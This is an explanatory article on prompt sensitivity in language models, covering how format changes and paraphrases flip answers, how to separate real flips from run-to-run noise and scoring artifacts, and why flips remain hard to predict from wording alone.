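# Predicting which prompt changes will alter a language model's answer

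## What it means for a prompt change to alter an answer

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to change its answer when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, any solved examples, the question, and the punctuation and line breaks between them. Prompt sensitivity occurs in both small open models and recent commercial ones, and no known method reliably predicts which changes will trigger it. This makes it hard to vouch for a system before deployment, because its users will not word their requests the way its testers did.

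A tiny change to a prompt can alter many of a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, label the stereotype in short passages as gender, profession, race or religion. Each prompt began with one solved example. In one version, a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer"; in the other, a space replaced each colon. The model labelled 4% of the passages correctly with the colons and 83% without them. Random guessing among four labels gets about 25% right, so the colons consistently pushed the model towards wrong labels rather than just adding noise.

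Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) put quiz questions to LLaMA 3.1. When they asked which American actor and comedian, known as Newman in *Seinfeld*, also stars in *The Exes*, the model correctly answered "Wayne Knight". When they asked for "the name of the American actor" who played Newman and appears in that series, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". Another pair of questions asks where the Blue and White Niles meet, which is Khartoum. One wording asks for the "city" and the other for the "geographical location", and the model answered "Khartoum" to one and "Sudan's confluence" to the other. Razavi and colleagues write that the "city" wording got the right answer, but their table prints "Khartoum" beside "geographical location", so the example shows that the answer changed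 but not which wording produced the correct one.

### From text to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Where it cuts depends on the neighbouring characters. In many tokenizers a space belongs to the word after it, so "passage:The" and "passage The" differ in the token for "The" as well as in the colon. A human reader sees the same request with a cosmetic difference, but the model receives two different sequences of numbers, with nothing in them to mark the difference as cosmetic.

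The model turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's list in the light of the tokens before it. The list at a given layer is the model's hidden state there. From the hidden state at the end of the prompt the model computes one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

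$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v(x)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Deterministic decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

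Testers also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. Sclar and colleagues use two methods. Probability ranking takes the valid option with the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. Prefix matching checks whether the model's written output begins with the expected answer. A model that writes "The answer is gender" fails prefix matching but may well pass under probability ranking. The 4% and 83% figures both come from probability ranking, so awkwardly phrased output cannot explain the gap between them.

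Suppose now that under prompt $x$ the answer $a$ has the highest score and $b$ is the runner-up. Write $s_a$ and $s_b$ for the two scores. The margin is the distance between them:

$$m(x) = s_a(x) - s_b(x)$$

A new wording $x'$ shifts both scores, and $b$ overtakes $a$ exactly when the shift in the margin, $m(x') - m(x)$, is negative and larger in size than $m(x)$. Whether the answer changes therefore depends on how close the two scores were under the old wording and on the size and direction of the shift. A tester with access to the scores can compute the old margin from a single run of the old prompt. The shift is harder to obtain, because computing it directly requires running the model on the new wording, which a prediction is meant to avoid.

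### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to a prompt's wording or format that is intended to preserve its meaning. Format changes are the cleanest kind because they alter separators, capitals, spacing, or list numbering but not the words. Their effects follow no obvious rule. In one task that Sclar and colleagues tested, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%; in another, putting "Passage" and "Answer" into capitals raised it from 37% to 44%.

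Paraphrases change the words, which makes it harder to be sure that the meaning stays the same. In the Nile questions, "Sudan's confluence" is a bad answer to "which city" and a vague but defensible answer to "which geographical location", so part of the change in the answer may come from a change in the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then judged whether each remaining pair asked for the same information, and a second program checked that each question logically implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. That agreement is good, but a few pairs may still not ask quite the same thing.

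Typing errors are perturbations too. Readers correct a dropped or doubled letter without noticing, but the tokenizer may split the misspelt word into several unusual pieces. Other perturbations change only the order of the solved examples, which *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists among the factors that outputs depend on, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates the options so that each one appears once in every position, and counts a change by the content of the chosen option rather than its letter. By this measure, a model that always answers "A" changes its answer at every rotation, because "A" labels a different option each time.

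These kinds of change can be combined. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) built the DOVE dataset by varying delimiters, option labels, instruction wording and other features jointly, producing thousands of perturbations for each item (one question or case, apart from the wording around it). Testers can run a sample of such a set, but they cannot run everything that users might type.

Some prompt changes fall outside the definition because they change what the user is asking for. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave models the same pair of sentences under prompts that stressed either support or contradiction between them. If the judgement moves towards contradiction under the second prompt, the prompt has worked as intended. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (2025) usefully splits the variation in a model's outputs into parts due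 to changed intent and changed phrasing, and a remainder due to the model's own uncertainty.

A flip is a change in the answer to an item caused by a perturbation, beyond what repeated runs of the same prompt produce. With some current models, run-to-run variation accounts for nearly all the observed changes. Ok and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and found that reordering the options changed 1.6% of its answers, while asking again in the same order changed 1.7%. For the weaker gpt-6-luna, the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, so reordering accounts for only about four percentage points of the 21.0%.

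### Three questions under one name

Research on prompt sensitivity often conflates questions that have different answers. One is how sensitive a model is on average. Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a metric for this that tracks how a model's predictions change across rephrasings. A cruder and more common measure is the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy over a set of equivalent templates. A template is the fixed wording and layout into which a tester inserts the items. Average sensitivity is fairly easy to guess from a model's accuracy. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the share of items whose answer changes on reordering falls as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

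Someone writing a prompt usually wants to know which template scores best on average, rather than whether a change will alter a particular answer. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) is a large study of this sort. It covers five models and 120 tasks, and sorts prompt changes by linguistic type, such as vocabulary, syntax or word form, to see which types raise performance. The resulting recommendation about wording applies to a task as a whole, and may not hold for every task.

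Knowing a model's average stability or its best template does not help much in predicting which perturbation will flip which item. A hospital that uses a model to sort referrals may know that the model is stable on average and that its template is the best of fifty, but not whether a particular referral would have been sorted differently if the doctor had phrased it differently. Much of the literature on sensitivity is about averages, and readers can easily mistake a good average result for a result about individual items.

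### Equal accuracy, different answers

Take 100 items and two templates, A and B, and suppose that each template gives the same answers however often anyone runs it. Both score 80. The items might divide like this:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong under A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right under each of two prompt templates, but ten items go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The difference in accuracy is zero, yet 20 results have changed. In general, if $r$ items go from right to wrong and $w$ from wrong to right, the difference in accuracy depends only on $w - r$, while the number of changed results is $w + r$. Two scores of 80 are therefore compatible with any even number of changed results from 0 to 40. This count can also miss changed answers, since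 the ten items that are wrong under both templates may have received a different wrong answer each time.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even though the marks on many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most frequent result across the wordings, using deterministic decoding. They marked factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy changed by 0.10 percentage points, while the marks changed on 13.94% of the questions. For the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy did not change, but 23.12% of the marks did. Some of these changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which does not affect accuracy. Many of the others cancelled out,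 as some answers became correct and others stopped being correct.

Cancellation also hides changes when one model grades another. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varies the judge's prompt in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model decides which of two responses is better. One change to the judge's criteria moved the total score by 0.49 points but altered 26.9% of the individual verdicts. Most of that was ordinary variation between runs, since the rate was only 6.7 percentage points higher than the disagreement between repeats of the unchanged prompt.

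In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of test questions without changing the questions themselves. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose by 0.3 points. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by an average of 10 points after a correction for chance, but gains on other questions offset this loss. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by only 3 points overall but by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth.

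### What a predictive theory would have to deliver

A theory that predicts flips must specify the item, the perturbation and the direction of the change before anyone runs the model on the new wording. The prediction can be based on any other information, including the text of both prompts, the model's answer and margin under the old prompt, its hidden states, and results from other models.

Each part of this test excludes something that looks like a prediction. A forecast that doesn't name the item, such as "about 20 of these 100 will change," only describes average sensitivity. The forecast must also name the perturbation, because although some items are more fragile than others, which ones change also depends on the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the questions that GPT-5.4 gained or lost under 10 tokens of invented words and those it gained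 or lost under 10,000. Ok and colleagues report that about a tenth of the items whose answers stay the same through one balanced set of option orders change in another.

Methods that partly succeed at predicting a change tend to predict its size but not its direction. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about a question by how much its results varied without the added text. This uncertainty was modestly related to the size of the change and hardly at all to whether the change helped or hurt. Direction matters to someone deciding whether to release a system, because a new wording could fix ten answers or break ten. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that any theory of prompting should describe which way behaviour moves as well as how far, although the prompts they study change the framing on purpose.

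Razavi and colleagues, whose PromptSET dataset pairs questions with rewordings, instead pose the task as predicting whether the model will answer a given wording correctly. Comparing the predictions for two wordings would indicate whether correctness would change, and in which direction, provided that both predictions were accurate enough for the difference between them to be meaningful.

A prediction method should also be compared with the baseline of always predicting no change. In the example with 100 items, that baseline is correct for 80 results. For gpt-6.1-sol with reordered options, it would be correct more than 98% of the time. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict flips. Two more useful measures are the share of actual flips it predicts and the number of false alarms it raises.

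## Measuring flips without counting false ones

To count flips, a tester runs every wording several times, checks that each rewording keeps the original meaning, scores the answers, and then compares the wordings item by item. Skipping a step inflates the count, because chance variation, a subtly different question, and a correct answer marked wrong all look like flips.

### A baseline from repeated runs

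Suppose a model answers "yes" to an item in 90% of runs under one wording and in 70% under another. A tester who runs each wording once will get two different answers 34% of the time. But two runs of the same wording also differ 18% of the time for the first wording and 42% for the second, an average of 30%. Only four of the 34 percentage points therefore come from the rewording.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, apply this subtraction to judges, which are language models that grade or compare texts. They put every item to a judge four times, twice under each of two wordings, and subtract the rate at which repeats agree from the rate at which the two wordings agree. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ under the two wordings, the expected difference for one item is

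$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This score is zero only if the model gives every answer equally often under both wordings. Because the gap is squared, moderate shifts produce low scores. For example, a shift from 90% to 70% scores four points, while a complete reversal scores 100. A model whose answers vary widely under a single wording can therefore score close to zero even though the change in wording affects it. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results when repeats agree less than 90% of the time, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

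The baseline also depends on how the tester reaches the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own ratings of summary coherence 99.8% of the time over a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave the tester no control over temperature. The apparent effect of rewording was also smaller in the harness, at 12.4 percentage points instead of 20.6. A baseline measured over a direct connection may therefore be wrong for the product people use.

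The subtraction gives a rate for a set of items, but showing that one particular item flipped takes more runs. Ten "yes" answers under one wording and ten "no" answers under the other are a flip, whereas six "yes" answers out of ten under one and four out of ten under the other could easily be chance. *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 comparisons between two responses, then checked how many runs a majority vote needs to match the 50-run majority. On average, it needed 11 runs to match with 95% probability. For the less stable half of the comparisons, 50 runs were too few.

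### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a token $v$ with score $z_v$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z_v/T}$. Lower values concentrate the probability on the top token. Even at zero, where decoding should be deterministic, the same prompt often gives different answers in practice.

This happens because computers round intermediate results, so the order of an addition can change its total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model's scores are sums of many terms. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), fast hardware routines choose the order of summation by the shape of the calculation, and that shape changes when a server processes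 several users' requests together. The resulting differences are in the last digits of the scores, but they are enough to swap the top two tokens when the margin is tiny. The model then generates every later token from different text.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), crediting researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that rounding alone does not fully explain the differences between runs. The individual routines can give identical results every time for the same batch of requests, but the batch changes between runs, and the user cannot control who else is sending requests at that moment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom routines that remove this dependence and produce outputs identical to the last bit. It also mentions that a provider may replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, which no change to the arithmetic can fix.

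The amount of variation that remains at temperature zero differs widely. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of their 25 judges at that setting, and agreement between repeats still ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task. Yagubyan found that 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority at temperature zero, down from about 13% and 14% at the default setting. He attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, but his protocol also shuffles the order of the two responses, which may cause some of it.

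### Checking that the meaning survived

A faulty pair of wordings creates false flips in every model tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which made a perfectly consistent judge appear to contradict itself. Their new version automatically checks that both wordings allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. No independent person or model has rated whether the forty pairs of instructions call for the same judgement, so small differences in meaning may remain.

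*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, uses a stricter procedure. One model rewrote 285 prompts. Two others separately judged whether each rewrite was equivalent to the original, preserved its constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. Either could reject a rewrite, and 262 prompts remained. The authors also read 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. They did not use the tested models' answers to select rewrites. Discarding the rewrites that caused flips would have guaranteed a reassuring result.

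*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard. It accepts any perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it, including typing errors and deleted function words. A model checked samples of every kind of change, three experts checked the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. This standard suits a study of messy user input, but a changed prompt can meet it and still be less clear than the original, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to harder text.

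### Is sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Even with sound wordings and enough runs, a marking scheme can create false flips. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that this problem explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research. They tested four open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. All runs used deterministic decoding.

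Hua and colleagues marked the answers in two ways. The first used rigid rules that depended on the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". For the mathematics problems in MATH, they extracted the final answer and tested whether it was algebraically equal to the reference. In the second, they gave a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the two answers matched.

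On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates; 1.7 would fit. Some templates told the model to begin its reply with a phrase such as "I have chosen option", so the probability of a bare option at the start of the reply may be a poor guide to the choice the model would go on to write.

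The marking also affected how the models ranked. For every pair of templates, Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the change in marking (the paper's introduction gives the first figure as 0.31).

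| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | not available | 0.81 |

MATH is the exception. Its rule-based marking recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were just as stable as with the judge. The problem is therefore marking that misses correct answers, whether or not a model does the marking. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the four open models still changed considerably under the judge, although models of similar strength can swap places over very small differences.

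Three students then marked 600 answers for each benchmark (50 questions under all 12 templates). Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 overall and lowest for NarrativeQA, at 0.67. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation and that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

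The same human marks show less stability on individual items. Only 73% of the 300 questions kept the same mark under all 12 templates, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. For ARC-Challenge, the students marked answers from Gemma-2, the model whose accuracy barely moved under the judge, and 7 of the 50 questions still changed between right and wrong. However, 12 templates give each question many chances to change. If every answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the question's usual mark, then $1 - 0.974^{12}$, or about 27%, of questions would show at least one change. The study also had no repeated runs, so some of the changes may be noise. It makes a strong case about average accuracy and model rankings, but it does not show that flips on individual items are rare.

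### What remains after better scoring

The FormatSpread experiments of Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of the prompt. Under exact matching, the median spread in accuracy across formats was between 12 and 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of this spread came from replies that matched none of the valid options. The share of valid replies correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and at 0.93 or more for the Falcon models. Some correlation is inevitable because a correct reply is always valid, but for Falcon the format seems mostly to have affected whether the model gave a valid answer at all.

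Ranking the valid options by probability removes unparseable replies and reduces the effect of formatting on accuracy. A single formatting change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under exact matching and in 11% under ranking. Still, LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the study, had a median accuracy spread of 17.1 points across 320 formats under ranking, and the spread was at least 29.2 points on a quarter of the tasks.

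This is weaker evidence against the artifact argument than it looks, because Hua and colleagues count probability ranking among the faulty methods. The FormatSpread prompts contain solved examples that show the model where its answer goes, which should make the ranking more trustworthy. But on the stereotype-labelling task, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under ranking, while Sclar and colleagues report that the same change lowered it from 61% to 33% under exact matching. If both results describe the same setup, a model that writes the right label 61% of the time should not rank it first only 4% of the time. One of the two scores is probably measuring something other than the model's answer, so the 78-point gap under ranking is poor evidence of how many answers a user would see change.

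Studies that accept equivalent answers still find changes, though fewer for strong models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For 3.1% of the problems, GPT-4.1's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across the wordings.

### Judges have prompts too

Using a model to grade answers adds a second prompt, whose wording can also change the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this effect with 880 items and 25 judge models from several companies, not including OpenAI. In one pair of prompts, the first asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both allow only "yes" or "no". Beyond the variation between repeats of the same prompt, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual accuracy, 4.5 on which of two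 responses people preferred, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant to a query. Agreement fell by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. Grouping those ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so most of the excess over the other tasks came from having more possible ratings.

Judges from the same company share training data and methods, so they aren't fully independent evidence. After an adjustment for this, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful.

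Yagubyan's rewording test is much smaller. He had two judges make the same 10 comparisons 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between prompts for 5 of the 20 judge-comparison pairs. He chose responses of similar quality, and when two responses are close, the majority over 20 runs can change by chance, so the rewording itself may have changed fewer than a quarter of the verdicts.

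Neither result overturns the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a reference answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. A tester who uses a judge should keep the judge's prompt fixed while varying the prompt under test, run the judge repeatedly on the same replies, and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. Without these checks, a change in the marks could come from either the judge or the model being tested.

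### From counts to indices

The same set of answers can yield very different flip rates, depending on how a tester counts flips. The tester can count the items on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer, or the items on which any two wordings produce different answers. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues' figure of 13.9% uses the first method; the second gives 29.7%. The second rate never falls as the tester adds wordings, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings the tester used.

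Several indices condense the answers into one number. PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), measures disagreement among equivalent prompts separately for each item, which makes it useful for finding fragile items. POSIX, by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), works with probabilities instead. Take $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. The sensitivity for this set is

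$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)}\right|$$

and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the sets in a dataset. Each term measures how much less or more likely a response becomes when another wording replaces the one that produced it. POSIX needs no correct answers and can handle long, open-ended responses. But it does not count flips. If a one-word answer falls from a probability of 0.8 to 0.6, it remains the model's answer, yet the index rises.

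Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness into two parts. If a model answers item $i$ correctly under a fraction $c_i$ of the wordings, the part due to wording is the average of $c_i(1-c_i)$, and the part due to some items being harder than others is the variance of the $c_i$. Wording accounts for about half of the total in most of the open models they tested and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The share due to wording can be large even when the flip rate is low. If a model answered every item correctly under 95% of the wordings, that share would be 100%, because no item would be harder than any other, yet one answer in twenty would be wrong. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and say that random variation may inflate the part due to wording.

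### How often current models flip

The most useful figures for recent models come from studies that subtract a baseline. Ok and colleagues found practically no effect for gpt-6.1-sol, but the only change they tested was reordering the options. In the JudgeSense data, rewording reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement by 1.6 percentage points on factual accuracy and 6.2 on coherence. The reductions for Claude Opus 4.7 were 3.0 and 18.0 points, although it ran at its provider's default temperature while the other judges ran at zero. These models' answers seldom depend on the instruction for simple yes-or-no decisions, but they still do for graded ratings.

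Other measurements of frontier models are harder to turn into flip rates. Romanou and colleagues compared accuracy on clean prompts with accuracy under the most harmful perturbation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes such as typos and altered spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate its ability. Having Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced the loss from word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

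*PSF-Med* (2026) reports flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about medical images. The 500 questions were selected because many models flipped on them, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions. Two smaller checks found mostly stable averages, though flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out in both. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse remembered information about a user, paraphrasing 50 samples changed one failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in average behaviour in four models.

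Frontier models have therefore had some testing, but no one appears to have measured how often paraphrases flip the answers of the largest reasoning models at full reasoning effort, beyond the flips that repeated runs of the same prompt produce. That is the measurement a deployer would most want. Most item-level data still come from small open models and older commercial ones such as GPT-4.1.

### Do larger models flip less?

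Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). On GSM8K, the share of problems whose original result differed from the majority fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. Long step-by-step reasoning also reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. On SimpleQA, the smallest model looked the most stable, at 9.1%, but it got none of the questions right, so its marks could only move between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

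Studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. Chatterjee and colleagues found that more parameters do not necessarily lower POSIX, although their main comparison covers only models of seven or eight billion parameters. *ProSA* found that larger models are not uniformly more robust, according to a summary in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026). Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found lower sensitivity in larger models, but they used an internal measure that can change even when the answer stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that size does not predict stability among three Qwen 3 judges.

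Part of this conflict comes from what the studies subtract. The JudgeSense results for factual accuracy show how:

| Qwen 3 judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement between repeats | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 85.2% | 91.2% | −6.0 |
| 14 billion | 88.8% | 93.0% | −4.2 |
| 32 billion | 95.2% | 99.6% | −4.4 |

Agreement across wordings rises steadily with model size on this task and the other three. Agreement between repeats of the same prompt also rises, and little of the trend remains after subtracting the disagreement between repeats. Larger judges give contradictory answers less often largely because they are less noisy. The subtraction probably also makes smaller judges look less sensitive to wording than they are, since noise hides the effect of wording.

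The larger Qwen 3 judge is more dependable for a user who asks only once. Its remaining answer changes are more clearly due to the wording, and a tester will not find them by rerunning the same prompt.

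## Predicting flips from the wording

The easiest way to predict a flip would be to use the text alone. A tester would compare the old and new wording and judge from past experience whether such differences change answers. This works only if features such as punctuation, length or vocabulary have similar effects across prompts.

Most studies of such features test whether they predict a template's accuracy, which is easier than predicting individual flips. Correct predictions of every flip and its direction would add up to the change in accuracy, so a feature that fails to predict accuracy can't predict every flip and its direction either.

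### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, generates prompt formats from a fixed set of rules called a grammar. The basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for text. Other rules join fields with a line break, a comma or some other mark, and build lists numbered with digits, letters or Roman numerals, with or without brackets. The grammar can change the capitals in a descriptor but never its words. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors.

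Extra rules keep the formats natural. Separators that match in the original format must change together. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must change to match.

Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with human-written instructions. They tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes up to 70 billion parameters, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Every format of a task used the same solved examples in the same order. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. For GPT-3.5, across 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

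### Testing one feature at a time

To find out whether any single formatting feature predicts accuracy, Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks, with 500 random formats per task and 250 items per format. They grouped the formats by one feature, such as the separator, and compared the groups' accuracies. They called the difference between two groups weak if the middle halves of their accuracies did not overlap, and strong if their whole ranges, excluding outliers, did not overlap.

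| Feature | Tasks with a weak difference | Tasks with a strong difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after the descriptor | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering style (A, 1 or I) | 45% | 10% |
| Mark between fields | 29% | 1% |
| Capitals in the descriptor | 3% | 0% |
| Brackets or dots around item numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Space between descriptor and item number | 0% | 0% |

These shares are only approximate. One task out of 31 is about 3%, so 1% cannot be right as a share of tasks. The ranking is still clear. Capitals, brackets and the spacing before item numbers barely help predict whether a format will do well. In a minority of tasks, separators and numbering styles are of some help.

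Even with the result for separators, a tester with a new task would know only that the separator might matter, not which one to avoid. A task counts towards the 22% if any two of the available separators differ strongly in their effect on performance, and Sclar and colleagues found no choice that predicted it consistently.

The same edit can also have opposite effects. Adding a space after each double colon raised accuracy from 8% to 64% in one task, but removing it raised accuracy from 42% to 62% in another. Even in the first task, removing the space raised accuracy from 25% to 55% when the two fields were on separate lines and the scoring used exact matching instead of probability ranking.

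Prompt length is also a weak predictor of spread. Across all models, the correlation between a task's average prompt length and its spread was −0.02 under probability ranking and 0.23 under exact matching. The one exception was LLaMA-2-7B under exact matching, with a correlation of 0.56, which would account for about 31% of the variation in spread. Sclar and colleagues report finding no feature that reliably predicts spread.

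### Chains of small edits

Even if single features of a format don't predict accuracy, similar formats might still perform similarly. A tester could then use a format's known accuracy to estimate the accuracy of similar formats. To test this, Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, with 300 chains for each of 24 tasks. If accuracy changed smoothly from format to format, it would often rise twice in a row or fall twice in a row. This happened in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others.

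Those are the rates that chance would produce. Three different accuracies can come in six orders, and only two of those orders rise or fall steadily, which gives 33.3%. If each edit instead had the same effect whatever the rest of the format, and was as likely to help as to harm, two edits to different features would push accuracy in the same direction half the time. Edits to the same feature would lower the expected rate somewhat, and Sclar and colleagues counted ties as breaks in the trend, so their test could miss a weak pattern but should have detected a strong one.

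This defeats step-by-step search, in which a tester tries a few small edits, keeps whichever one helps, and repeats. The method works only if good formats lie close together, so that one improvement leads towards the next. If one successful edit doesn't help the tester find the next, the search is no better than picking formats at random, and it may stop at a mediocre format whose neighbours are all worse. FormatSpread's search therefore treats each format as a separate option. Prediction is difficult for the same reason, since results from two tested formats are little help in predicting the result for an untested one between them.

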